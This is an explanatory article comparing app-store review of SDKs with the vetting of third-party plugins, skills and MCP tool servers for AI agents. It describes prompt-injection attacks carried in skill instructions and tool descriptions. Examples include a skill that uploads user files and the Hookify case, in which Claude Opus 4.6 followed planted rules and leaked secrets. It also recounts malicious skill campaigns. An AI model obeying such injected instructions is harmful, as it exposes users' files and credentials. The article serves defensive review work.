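# Reviewing third-party plugins for AI agents: what app stores' control of SDKs can teach

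## SDKs inside apps and plugins inside AI agents

Plugin review means checking outside code and instructions before an AI agent loads them. The companies that run app stores, mainly Apple and Google, have long faced a similar task with software development kits (SDKs), the packages of outside code that developers build into phone apps. In both cases, a host program (the phone app or the AI agent) gives its own access to a supplier, the person or company that publishes the package. The host's users may never have heard of the supplier.

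### What an SDK is and what it can reach

Google's guidance for Android developers describes an SDK as one or more code libraries through which an outside company distributes a service that apps rely on. A developer who wants to show adverts or collect crash reports can add a supplier's SDK instead of writing that part of the app. According to Google's *SDK Runtime overview*, this lets developers concentrate on what sets their app apart and leave the rest to specialists.

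Most commercial apps contain several SDKs. *Explaining tracking SDK* (Rijo, 2026) describes SDKs that trace an installation back to the advert that prompted it, log what users do, display adverts, or record consent. It also cites trial testimony that Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, was in roughly 1.5 million apps, including 97% of the top thousand on Android.

When the developer builds the app with a chosen version of the SDK, the supplier's compiled code becomes part of the file that goes to the store. On the user's phone, that code normally starts when the app starts and then runs on its own schedule. Google's advertising SDK, for instance, collects the phone's IP address, the user's interactions with the app, diagnostic information and device identifiers without further work by the developer. A website owner can delete a tracking tag in an afternoon, but removing an SDK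 from an app, as Rijo points out, requires a new release.

Android runs each app in a sandbox that stops it from reading another app's data or dialling the phone without permission, as the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains. An SDK runs inside its host app's sandbox, so it has the same permissions as the host and can also access the host's memory and storage, as Google acknowledges. If a user lets a weather app see the phone's location, an advertising SDK inside that app can read the location too, even though the permission request was made in the weather app's name. Because SDKs inherit permissions in this way, a store that has approved an app's own code still has to worry about the third-party code inside it.

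### Agents, skills and tool servers

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task. The model proposes a step, such as opening a file or querying a website, and the program performs it and returns the result to the model as text. The model's context is all the text it has to work from at a given moment, including the user's request, the operator's standing instructions and the results so far. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes current agents as planning several steps ahead, running code and using outside services with little human oversight.

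A plugin is any third-party package that someone adds to an agent. It may be a skill, a tool server, or a bundle of both. The AI companies tend to keep the word for the bundle. OpenAI's *Package your plugin* has developers assemble skills and connections to tool servers into one installable package, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines plugins for its coding agent Claude Code in much the same way, with a few further component types. The everyday examples in OpenAI's *Plugins* include a Gmail plugin that lets its Codex agent read and manage mail, and a Slack plugin that summarises channels and drafts replies. (The "ChatGPT Plugins" of 2023 and 2024 were an earlier mechanism, which OpenAI has shut down. Their code ran only on the suppliers' own servers.)

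A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows for a particular kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it. Under Agent Skills' *Specification* the folder needs only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. A harmless one might read:

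```
---
name: meeting-notes
description: Tidies rough meeting notes. Use when the user pastes notes.
---

Put decisions first, then tasks, with the person responsible for each.
If a task has no deadline, ask the user for one.
```

Agents load skills in stages. At startup, the host places the name and description of every installed skill in the model's context, using about 100 tokens for each (a token is a word or part of one). If the model matches a skill's description to the user's request, it opens the full instructions. It uses scripts and reference files only when the instructions call for them. Because the supplier writes the description, it has some influence over when the agent picks the skill. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code the names and descriptions stay in context on every turn, even in sessions where nobody uses the plugin.

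A tool server is a program that offers an agent tools it can call, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting ten agents to ten tools could take a hundred separate integrations. Now any agent that supports MCP can use any server that supports it. Adoption has been fast. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the libraries for building with MCP recently passed 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year.

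The standard example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is a weather service. The host first asks the server what tools it has. The server returns an entry named "get_weather", a sentence explaining that the tool gets the current weather for a location, and the form of input it expects, a city name or zip code. That explanatory sentence is the tool description, the text that tells the model what a tool does and when to call it. When a user asks about the weather in New York, the model produces a call:

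```json
{ "name": "get_weather", "arguments": { "location": "New York" } }
```

The host sends the call to the server, the server returns "72°F and partly cloudy", and the host adds this to the context so that the model can answer. By design, the model may find and call tools on its own. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

### Code that runs and text that the model follows

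A plugin can act in two ways, which *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) calls the code channel and the instruction channel. The paper uses these terms for skills, but the same division holds for tool servers.

The code channel is familiar from SDKs. A script in a skill, or a tool server on the user's own computer, runs as a program with whatever access the host gives it. Anthropic tells Claude Code users, "What the plugin runs, it runs as you." The main specification of the Model Context Protocol classes tools as arbitrary code execution and treats a server's descriptions of its own tools as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The model offers little protection here. Li and colleagues point out that when a skill directs the agent to run a bundled script, the model receives the script's output but never sees its source.

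SDKs have no counterpart to the instruction channel. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with a skill for summarising CSV files (plain-text tables). The skill's last step is to upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. The skill's folder needs no malicious code, because the agent can already send files and the written instruction is enough to direct it. Tool descriptions and tool results also reach the model as text in its context.

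Models are vulnerable to this because nothing separates instructions from material the model should only read. Li and colleagues compare this to a weakness databases once had. A well-built database query keeps the command and the user's data in separate channels, so a name typed into a form cannot become a command. A skill's instructions and the data it works on are both natural language, and the model processes them identically. Prompt injection is text that exploits this by getting a model to follow instructions its user or operator did not give. The text need not come from the plugin's supplier. A legitimate mail plugin can pass on a malicious email, and OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells plugin developers to assume that such text will reach their servers.

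Malicious instructions are harder for a reviewer to spot in a skill than in a web page or email. An email that gives an agent instructions is suspicious for that reason alone, but a skill is made up of instructions, so the reviewer has to judge whether each one serves the skill's stated purpose.

Putting the supplier's code in a separate process helps less than it would with an SDK. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the information it needs and not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. That is an improvement on an SDK that shares its host's memory. But the server's text still goes to a model that may have access to the user's files and several other suppliers' tools, and a sentence in a tool description can affect how the model uses all of them.

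### How SDKs and plugins compare

In the table, the deployer is the organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for its use. Skills and tool servers have separate columns because they differ in where they run and who can change them.

| | SDK in an app | Skill in an agent | Tool server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the code | The app's developer | The user or deployer installs it; the model picks when to use it | The user or deployer connects it; the model picks when to call it |
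| Whose permissions it uses | The app's | The agent's, which are often the user's own | On the user's computer, often the user's own; on a remote server, any account access the user grants |
| Where it runs | Inside the app, on the phone | Instructions in the model's context; scripts wherever the agent runs commands | On the user's computer or the supplier's servers |
| Who can change it | The supplier, but the app's developer must build the new version into a release | The supplier, or anyone who takes over the skill's source | The supplier; on a remote server, at any time |
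| What decides its behaviour in use | Its code and the data it receives | The model's reading of the instructions, the request and the rest of the context | The model's choice of call and inputs, then the server's code |

A plugin's permissions and where it runs vary from one product to another. Li and colleagues found that the same SKILL.md ran in a sandbox through Anthropic's API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code. Claude Code has since added optional isolation. A reviewer who approves a skill for one product has therefore learned little about what it can access in another.

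The row on changes matters because a user approves a skill once, and the approval carries over to later sessions. The approval is tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its text, so it also covers any later edits to the instructions, whoever makes them. With a remote tool server, there may be no new package to inspect, because the MCP specification allows the list of tools to change over time.

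But the comparison with SDKs is weakest in the last row. Though an SDK can behave differently on different phones, and finding out why may take a lot of work, the explanation lies in its code and the data that code receives. With a skill, part of the explanation lies in the model, so a reviewer can read all of a short SKILL.md and still not know what an agent will do with it. Li and colleagues report that models respond differently to identical attacks carried by skills, and note that inspecting a skill cannot reveal every behaviour it will produce across all the requests users might make.

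### Malicious, vulnerable and over-collecting code

Reviewers look for three different faults, and surveys of plugins often count them together.

Malicious code or instructions are there to harm the user, for example by stealing passwords. An attacker who takes over an honest supplier's account can add them to a package that was harmless when people installed it. Vulnerable code has a legitimate purpose but contains a weakness that someone else could exploit, such as a script that downloads the latest version of another package without checking it. Code that collects too much takes more data than its function requires or than the user knows about, though it may be neither hostile nor faulty. Google concedes that app developers may not be fully aware of what the SDKs in their apps collect. The plugin equivalent might be a weather tool that asks for a full home address when it needs only the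 city.

The difference affects how to read the figures in this field. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025 and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. They counted deliberate malice, careless coding and merely dangerous patterns, such as overly broad file access, as vulnerabilities because their scanner could not reliably tell these apart. Only 5.2% of the skills showed patterns severe enough to strongly suggest malicious intent, and even those patterns do not prove it.

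Skills are hard to classify even by hand. Yang and colleagues classify them by intent as well as by harm: malicious if the aim is to compromise the user, suspicious if the aim is unclear, risky if the purpose is legitimate but the behaviour could do damage, and benign otherwise. They applied this scheme to 157 skills that earlier researchers had labelled malicious, all from public hubs, the catalogues from which users install plugins. They confirmed 95 as malicious, judged 34 benign, and classed the remaining 28 as risky or suspicious. The classification matters because each problem needs a different response. A malicious package calls for removal and perhaps a ban on its supplier, a vulnerable one for a repair, and one that collects too much data for a narrower request or an honest disclosure.

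### The steps of approval

The common package format for plugins leaves all of these judgements to others. Agent Plugins 1.0, which maintainers from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published in 2026, has no permission model, no sandboxing requirement and no means of verifying who made a package, as Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, state openly. They defend the omission on the ground that a code editor and a managed corporate platform owe their users different things. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, likewise assigns installation, permissions and approval to each agent product. Whoever takes on the approval of a plugin then has nine things to do, roughly in this order:

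1. Settle who reviews the plugin: the hub, the AI company or the deployer.
2. Identify the supplier and establish who answers for the plugin.
3. Compare the supplier's declaration of data, permissions and actions with what the plugin does.
4. Scan the code and the instructions for known signs of trouble.
5. Test how the model behaves with the plugin installed.
6. Limit the files, accounts and networks that the plugin can reach.
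7. Hold the installation to the reviewed version until someone has checked the next one.
8. Monitor what the plugin does in use.
9. Remove a plugin that fails, including the copies already installed, and ban its supplier where the facts warrant it.

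## Choosing who does the review

A deployer can rely on four kinds of reviewer. The owner of a platform may run a store and approve everything in it. An open hub may let suppliers publish freely while it scans their packages and shows users the results. An AI company may run a curated directory for its own agent. Or the deployer may review plugins itself and keep a private catalogue of those its staff can install. Deployers can also combine these, for example by allowing only plugins that an AI company has already listed into a private catalogue.

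| | What the reviewer checks | Who pays | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform store | Every app and update, including the SDKs inside, against the store's rules | The store's owner, which earns commission on sales | Faults the reviewers miss; apps that change after approval |
| Open hub | Packages, using automated detectors; on some hubs, nothing | The hub, for any scanning; users, for all further checks | Attacks the detectors miss; warnings that users ignore |
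| AI company's directory | Listings, tool descriptions and skills, mostly by automated scan; some plugins by hand | The AI company; suppliers prepare test accounts and examples | Hidden changes on a supplier's server; plugins that users install from elsewhere |
| Private catalogue | The plugin in the deployer's own setting, with its real files and accounts | The deployer | Whatever its staff lack the time or skill to find |

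### Platform stores

Apple's reviewers evaluated more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or about 25,000 a day, and rejected over 2 million of them, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). The rejections included nearly 800,000 updates to existing apps. Apple turned down over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations and over 371,000 because they were spam, copied other apps or misled users.

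In the same year, Google kept over 1.75 million apps that broke its policies off its Play store and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It runs over 10,000 safety checks on each app it publishes. Apple and Google both use AI to flag suspicious patterns for their human reviewers. Their totals can't be used to rank them, because Google counts apps while Apple counts submissions, which can include the same app several times. Neither company reports how many apps failed because of an SDK.

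The totals show how much work the stores do, but not how many bad apps they let through. The share of faults that a review catches depends on a number that neither company reports:

```
share caught = faults caught / (faults caught + faults missed)
```

Apple's count of 443,000 privacy rejections doesn't show what share of violations its reviewers caught. Even if every rejection was correct, the reviewers caught about 99% of violations if they missed 4,500, but only half if they missed 443,000. Rejections also rise when developers submit more bad apps, even if reviewers are no better at spotting them, and Apple notes that AI development tools are driving a surge in submissions. To estimate how many violations reviewers miss, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of approved apps, or submit apps with known faults and count how many pass.

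Apple reports that in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities and then changed their software to commit fraud. That figure is a minimum, since it covers only the apps Apple found. Some of them may have been harmless when reviewed, in which case a stricter first review would not have helped. Remote tool servers make this problem worse because suppliers can change them at any time.

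A store also protects only the people who use it. In 2025, Google's built-in Android scanner identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside the Play store. A deployer benefits most from a compulsory store when it can lock its staff's devices to that store and has no software reviewers of its own. But it must follow the store's rules and cannot waive them.

Apple may extend this arrangement to agents. According to MacRumors' *Apple Weighs an App Store for AI Agents* (2026), Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported on 6 December 2026 that the company had discussed an App Store for AI agents internally. *Apple Has Discussed an App Store for AI Agents, Bloomberg Reports* (Faisal, 2026) traces the story to Gurman's Power On newsletter and describes one version of the idea, in which downloading an iPhone app would also install that app's agent. Users would then get an agent by choosing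 an app, much as they get SDKs now. Apple has announced no plans or timetable.

### Open hubs

Open hubs differ widely in how much they check. Yang and colleagues list the detectors that five of them run on submitted skills:

| Hub | Detectors |
|---|---|
| ClawHub | Its own rule-based scanner; skillspector (NVIDIA); AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) |
| skillmd.com | SkillMD Review (its own); skill-scanner (Cisco); skillspector (NVIDIA) |
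| skills.sh | Agent Trust Hub (Gen Digital); Agent Scan (Snyk); Socket (Socket) |
| SkillsMP | None |
| skills.rest | None |

SkillsMP is no backwater. It indexes over four million skill files, and its popular skills have recorded millions of installations.

A hub that runs detectors still has to decide what to do with the results. In March 2026 Gen Digital's detector rated a skill called deepseek-api CRITICAL. The skill downloaded a script from a little-known site and ran it immediately. skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026) shows the rating with a warning not to use the script "without thorough review", which leaves that review to the user. OpenClaw, the agent project that ClawHub serves, rates a plugin for DeepSeek's models as benign but still tells users to check its listing and the access it requests before they install it.

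Warnings are less effective when they are too common. On ClawHub, NVIDIA's skillspector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills for which Yang and colleagues collected its results. Users who followed that advice would give up nearly half of these skills, but those who got used to ignoring it could miss a correct warning. That would be dangerous, because attackers have distributed hundreds of malicious skills through ClawHub in a campaign called ClawHavoc, which came to light in February 2026.

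An open hub suits experiments on a machine that holds no valuable files or logins. It may also be the only source of a specialised plugin. A deployer that wants such a plugin for real work can reasonably reject it over a bad label, but a good label is not enough to approve it, because detectors miss some attacks.

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, is moving from an informal collection of plugins towards an official store. It launched its agent platform, DeepSeek Harness, in August 2026. By 4 November, suppliers and hobbyists had produced about 35,000 third-party plugins, and roughly 60% of active users had made or installed at least one. These figures come from DeepSeek's own announcement, as reported by the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个*, 2026).

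For now, DeepSeek's website sends people looking for community plugins to a GitHub topic, a tag that developers attach to their own projects. An experimental feature also lets users add plugin indexes run by third parties and install from them, according to *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. DeepSeek plans an official marketplace to make plugins easier to distribute and find, and has promised better plugin security alongside it, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026).

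Volume alone need not prevent DeepSeek from reviewing all 35,000 of its plugins, since Apple receives that many submissions in less than two days. Deciding what a reviewer should do with each plugin is harder, because the plugin's effect depends partly on a model.

### AI companies' directories

OpenAI and Anthropic have rules for the instructions a plugin gives the model as well as for its code. Both forbid suppliers to steer the model towards or away from other plugins. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* ban descriptions that tell the model to prefer one plugin over another, and tool names such as "pick_me" or "best". Anthropic bars suppliers from interfering with Claude's use of other tools and from hiding or encoding instructions. It also bans plugins that have Claude fetch instructions on how to behave from an outside source. Without that last rule, a supplier could pass review with a harmless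 skill and put the real instructions on a web page afterwards.

Other rules make a plugin easier to inspect. OpenAI requires a separate tool for each operation, so that a supplier cannot hide some operations behind one general-purpose tool. Anthropic rejects any tool that can both read and change data. It would reject a tool called "api_request" that could fetch or delete a record, even if the tool's description explained the difference. The separation also matters in use because Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user each time, but always asks before running a destructive one.

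The companies also limit what plugins may collect. OpenAI tells suppliers not to ask for the full conversation "just in case", and forbids them from collecting passwords, government identity numbers or protected health information. Anthropic bars plugins from extracting data from Claude's memory, the user's chat history or uploaded files.

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* sets out how the company applies its rules:

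1. The supplier verifies its identity and uploads the package.
2. Automated checks examine the listing and any skills.
3. If the plugin uses a tool server, the supplier proves that it controls the server's web domain, and OpenAI scans the tools.
4. For a plugin with a tool server, the supplier also provides a video, a test account if users must sign in, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should not. OpenAI's examples for a notes plugin include "Delete all my notes" among the requests to refuse.
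5. A review team decides. A supplier that disagrees can appeal by replying to the rejection email.
6. After publication, OpenAI scans the tool server daily and holds back changes to tools that fail its checks.

A plugin that contains only skills does not need the test requests in step 4, which give examples of what the agent should and should not do. Its skills still have to pass an automatic scan. Reviewers therefore get the least evidence of how the model behaves for the plugins that depend most on how it reads ordinary prose.

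Anthropic automatically scans each connector (its term for a connection to a tool server) that a supplier submits, and by default lists it with a "Community" label. If Anthropic considers a listing highly useful, it may then select it for a closer "Verified" review, in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. This puts reviewers' time where most users will benefit, but a little-used connector with access to sensitive accounts may never get the closer review. Tools run the same way under either label, so a deployer that wants only Verified connectors has to exclude the others itself.

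Anthropic does not accept skills on their own in this directory, so a supplier has to bundle them in a plugin. Anthropic also has a plugin directory for Claude Code on GitHub. All submissions there pass automated screening, and those that pass a stricter human review receive an "Anthropic Verified" badge, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026), an e-commerce news item.

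The software company Red Hat was more critical in August 2026, writing that the Claude Code marketplace had no central vetting, no code signing and no sandbox. If the screening works as Shopifreaks describes, the claim of no central vetting is too strong for the official directory. But Anthropic concedes much of the point in the introduction to its *Claude Code Plugins Directory*, where it warns that it does not control what plugins contain and cannot verify that they will work as intended or stay the same.

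A plugin can pass harmful instructions to a model even when its supplier isn't malicious. Hookify, a plugin from the official marketplace, read rule files from the user's project folder and passed their contents to the model through a channel that the model trusted. Red Hat recounts that researchers at Pluto Security wrote five malicious instructions in the style of ordinary project rules, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed all five, leaking secrets from the user's machine. Anthropic closed the report, saying that the plugin was working as designed because the user had already agreed to trust the folder. Later models may resist those five instructions, but a deployer that relies on the marketplace should know that Anthropic doesn't consider this kind of attack its responsibility.

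A curated directory is a sensible choice for widely used plugins from established companies, particularly when the agent handles moderately sensitive material. It saves each deployer from repeating the same basic checks.

### A private catalogue

Only the deployer knows what its agent can reach. Suppose a payroll office wants a plugin that tidies spreadsheets. A hub's detector finds that the plugin contains a script that reads files, which is normal for such a plugin. The office knows that the folder with its spreadsheets also contains employees' bank details, so it can refuse the plugin or allow it only for an agent that works on copies. It also knows which agent product its staff use, and therefore what access the plugin would have.

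OpenAI tells suppliers that want a plugin for private or workspace-only use to connect their server directly instead of submitting it to the public directory. This is convenient for a company that wants to give its staff software it wrote itself, but the company's own review may be the only one the plugin gets.

Reviewing a plugin is mostly careful reading. Red Hat advises reading a skill as if it were code that runs with full permissions, and looking for instructions to open files unrelated to the task, send data to an outside address, or hide a step from the user. A legitimate skill may contain some of these, so none of them alone shows that a skill is malicious. Red Hat also wants plugin maintainers to have a second person approve every change, and two people approve changes to sensitive files. A deployer could adopt the same rule for admitting plugins to its catalogue.

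All of this takes staff time, and a small organisation may have nobody who can judge a script. A short catalogue helps, since ten closely read plugins are safer than two hundred skimmed ones. The catalogue fails if employees can install plugins from elsewhere, so the deployer has to block other sources in the agent's settings or on the device. A private catalogue is worth the effort when an agent can reach customer records, spend money or change systems that other people depend on.

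### The gatekeeper's own interests

Whoever approves plugins can also use that power for commercial ends. OpenAI expects plugins to provide functions that its products do not already have built in. There is an innocent reason for this rule, since near-duplicates would make it harder for users and models to choose a plugin. But the rule also gives OpenAI the means to exclude a competitor with a better version of a feature that ChatGPT already has, though it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

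Anthropic reserves the right to refuse or remove any software at any time and for any reason, but it promises free listing, a single review process and no preferred connectors. It also allows strategic partnerships, which only Anthropic can initiate, and in rare cases it negotiates different directory terms for them. Suppliers largely have to trust that Anthropic will treat them equally.

Apple would have more at stake with a store for agents. Faisal estimates that $40 billion of its annual revenue is at risk, including income from the App Store and Google search. An agent that books a table or manages a calendar could replace several apps, so Apple would be reviewing software that threatened its own income. Apple may have a similar conflict of interest when it acts against tools that generate apps, since it also makes developer tools. DeepSeek has taken a more open position. 凤凰网科技 reports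 that third parties can replace Harness's built-in features under DeepSeek's design principle that everything is a plugin.

Gatekeepers also block software that people would find useful. Anthropic does not normally accept plugins that transfer money or mainly generate images with AI. OpenAI allows plugins to sell only physical goods, so a language tutor could not use one to sell a pack of lessons. The ban on transfers has an obvious safety rationale, because an injected instruction could empty an account, but it is harder to see the danger in selling lessons.

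Defenders of curation can reply that an open hub leaves the checking to users, who are poorly placed to do it. DeepSeek recommends running Harness in a dedicated virtual machine or a container with limited privileges, which is sound advice, but many office workers could not follow it. Developers are the users best able to read a plugin's source code, but Red Hat believes that most of them install Claude Code plugins without reading any of it.

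The conflict of interest does less damage when a deployer can install plugins without the gatekeeper's approval. OpenAI's directory does not accept plugins with lifecycle hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session), but users can install such plugins manually in the desktop version of Codex. Manual installation limits OpenAI's power over suppliers, but it also lets in unreviewed code. A deployer can keep the benefit and reduce the risk by letting its own reviewers, but not individual employees, install plugins this way.

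## Identifying the supplier and assigning responsibility

Reviewers need to know who made a plugin and who is responsible if it causes harm. App stores settled responsibility first, by making app developers responsible for the SDKs they include.

### Making the app developer answer for the SDK

Google requires developers to treat any data an SDK collects inside their app "as if they collected it directly". If an advertising SDK in a weather app breaks Google's rules, the weather app is in violation and Google can reject its next release. Apple's *Third-party SDK requirements* makes developers responsible for all the code an SDK adds to their app, and Apple's *App Review Guidelines* name advertising networks and analytics services. Since December 2020, developers have also had to cover these partners when they answer Apple's questions about an app's privacy practices, according to Apple's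 *Upcoming Requirements*.

This rule lets the store hold the app's developer accountable. The store has an agreement with the developer and can block their releases, but it may have no dealings with the SDK's supplier. The rule also stops the developer and supplier from blaming each other while the data transfers continue.

App stores can also spread a supplier's fix by pressing apps to adopt it. After Google tightened its user data policy in 2021, the data company mParticle stopped its Android SDK from automatically collecting the Android ID, which identifies a device. Google then warned developers still using older versions that it would block their future submissions, typically from mid-2022, according to mParticle's *Why is Google Play warning me about a non compliant SDK version*.

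But the rule works only if developers can find out what an SDK does. Many SDKs arrive as compiled code, which a small company is unlikely to be able to inspect. Google tells developers to know which permissions an SDK uses, yet admits that it "cannot always detect all permissions" itself. It advises developers with questions about an SDK's compliance to ask the supplier, even though the supplier's word may be what they doubt.

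The Russian internet company VK publishes a sample appeal for developers whose apps Google has blocked because of VK's MyTracker SDK. In it, the developer tells Google that it had a similar warning the year before and has since submitted a corrected version of the SDK. The developer thus ends up defending code it did not write. Making developers liable gives them a reason to choose SDKs carefully without providing the information they need to do so.

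### Reaching the SDK's supplier

Google has therefore built direct links to suppliers. Its SDK Index is a public catalogue of widely used commercial SDKs that shows who makes each one, how many apps use it and which permissions Google has detected. It lists only SDKs used in at least 100 apps with 100 million installations between them, so it omits the obscure SDKs that developers most need help with. If a supplier has not registered, Google takes the supplier's name from a file in the SDK's package.

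Suppliers register through Google's SDK Console by giving an organisation name, an email address and the SDK's identifier in Maven, a system for distributing code libraries. They must then publish a new version of the SDK containing a verification file, which shows that they can publish under the SDK's name, though someone who stole the supplier's login could do the same. Registered suppliers receive crash reports and can warn app developers about faulty versions. They also get a badge in the Index. Next to the badge, Google reminds app developers that they are still responsible for the SDKs they use.

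Google asks more of suppliers whose SDKs show adverts to children. If an app is only for children, any advertising SDK in it must be a version the supplier has certified as compliant. Under Google's Families Self-Certified Ads SDK Program, the supplier must give Google enough information to check this, such as a test app, and must certify every new release. Google does not guarantee that the information suppliers give it is accurate.

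The approved list in Google's *Participate in the Families Self-Certified Ads SDK Program* has 14 entries, three of them Google's own products. Each entry names a minimum version "or later", so developers have to trust that the supplier certified the latest release. Google stopped taking applicants after 31 October 2024. In its *Families Self-Certified Ads SDK Policy*, Google promised to reopen the programme in 2025, but it was still closed in mid-2026, so a new supplier could not join even if it had better safeguards.

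Apple relies on digital signatures. It currently lists 86 common SDKs, including parts of Google's Firebase and Facebook's login kit, that need a privacy manifest (a file describing their data practices). Listed SDKs that come as compiled code must also be signed. These requirements apply to new apps and to updates that add a listed SDK. Apple set 1 May 2024 as the start date in a notice that Progressive Robot's *Reminder* reproduces.

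A signature works as follows:

1. The supplier signs the SDK with a private key.
2. When a developer first uses the SDK, Apple's app-building program, Xcode, records the signer's identity, according to Nonstrict's transcript of an Apple talk.
3. If a later version has a different signer or no signature, Xcode refuses to build the app.
4. The developer finds out why, then either accepts the change or discards the new version.

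If the supplier issues its own certificate, Xcode shows only a fingerprint, a string of characters for the developer to compare with the expected one. Apple's *Verifying the origin of your XCFrameworks* notes that a signer may change for innocent reasons, such as the sale of the SDK to another company. A matching signature is good evidence that the new version comes from the same source as the old one. It does not show that the source was honest, and it gives no protection if someone steals the key.

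Apple's list also omits the SDKs of the big advertising networks, even though these networks have a commercial interest in users' data. AppLovin, one such network, tells developers in its guidance *Privacy Manifests* that the omission exempts them.

### Verified developers and faked popularity

Stores also check the people who publish apps. Google argues that verification ties every app to a real person or company and makes it harder for offenders to return under a new name. Google is now extending the requirement beyond its own store. According to its *Please review this important update*, an app will install on certified Android devices only if a verified developer has registered it. Students and hobbyists can skip full verification if they distribute to a limited number of devices.

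In 2025 Apple refused more than 138,000 developer enrolments and terminated 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns. Over 306,000 new developers joined that year. The refusals suggest that enrolment checks stop many people, but all 193,000 terminated accounts had got past them. Neither Apple nor Google says how many of the developers it removed were SDK suppliers. A supplier that publishes no apps of its own may never go through these checks.

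People who know nothing about a supplier often judge it by its popularity, which attackers can fake. In 2025, Apple blocked nearly 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews, about 15% of the 1.3 billion it processed. It also kept nearly 11,500 potentially fraudulent apps off its charts. Google blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews, some meant to raise an app's score and others to lower a rival's. If a plugin hub shows ratings or download counts without comparable policing, users see figures that suppliers have a strong incentive to inflate.

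### What hubs can check about a plugin's supplier

The common plugin format cannot show who made a package, so hubs need checks of their own, such as OpenAI's on identity and domains. A supplier can pass one kind of check and fail another:

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | A person or company has given identity details | The details are stolen, or the person is dishonest |
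| Control of a domain or code repository | The supplier can make changes there | The address imitates a better-known one |
| Verified name | The supplier is the project or company it appears to be | An attacker takes over the real supplier's account |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this file | The signer is malicious, or other files in the package are |
| Badge | Whatever the hub says it shows | Users take it for a general promise of safety |

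Account checks are most useful against bulk publishing. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* reports that attackers put 386 malicious skills on ClawHub between 31 January and 2 February 2026. The skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools, and all used the same control server. If ClawHub had required a verified identity and limited how many skills a new supplier could publish, the attackers would have needed many identities or much more time.

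Badges cause confusion because they can stand for different checks. Google's shows that a supplier has registered, while Anthropic's "Verified" label shows that a plugin has had a closer review. In November 2026 ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) described a malicious skill listed on skills.sh with three security audits, all marked PASS. The same attacker's packages contained a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. The updater loaded a malicious file from the folder beside it, so a check of the updater's signature alone would have found nothing wrong.

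### The cloned Paperclip skills

If nobody checks a supplier's name, an attacker can pose as a well-known one. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a campaign in the summer of 2026 to a GitHub account called karli-paperclip, which imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use.

On 2 July the attacker registered the domain getpaperclipp.com, with a double p, and copied the whole Paperclip project into a new GitHub organisation, getpaperclipai. The real organisation is paperclipai. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, and one already showed 2,264 installations. The skill files were still identical to the originals.

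On 11 July the attacker added an installation guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched the computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker. That day the skills reached number 8 on the hub's trending list. By 2 August the hub's counters for the family added up to more than 1.7 million installations.

Zenity Labs stresses that this total is not a count of victims. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installations and the six listed skills had 46,600 in total, so all six must have had nearly the same number. People or programs probably installed them as a set, and the hub counted each set six times. Individual skills later showed almost 300,000 installations each, which fits the same pattern. The number of sets installed may therefore have been under 300,000, and that figure could include repeated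 or automated installations. Zenity Labs does not say whether the attacker inflated the counters, but thousands of installations within three days of a project's creation should make a reviewer suspicious.

A check on names could have stopped the skills on 5 July, when a scan of the skill files would have found nothing. Hubs could follow Apple, whose guidelines have barred developers since November 2025 from using another developer's icon, brand or product name without approval, according to *Apple updates App Store rules on data use* (Sifaoui, 2025). A hub could hold any new supplier whose name closely resembles an established one until the original project replies. It would have to let honest copies through under a distinct name, since open-source developers routinely copy and adapt one another's work.

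Verifying the person behind the account might also have helped. The attacker published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python code, on 13 July, and researchers spotted it in under two hours. A week later the attacker published another, and researchers spotted it within an hour. But the attacker's skills stayed up on skills.sh until August. If PyPI and skills.sh had shared a verified identity, the first discovery could have led skills.sh to the same person's skills.

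A domain check would not have stopped the attacker, who owned getpaperclipp.com. A signature would not have helped either, since the attacker could have signed every version with the same key. No identity check deals with the takeover of an honest supplier. *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers one such case. In another, the attacker behind the fake "improved" skills used a stolen GitHub token to place malicious files in 20 real developers' repositories.

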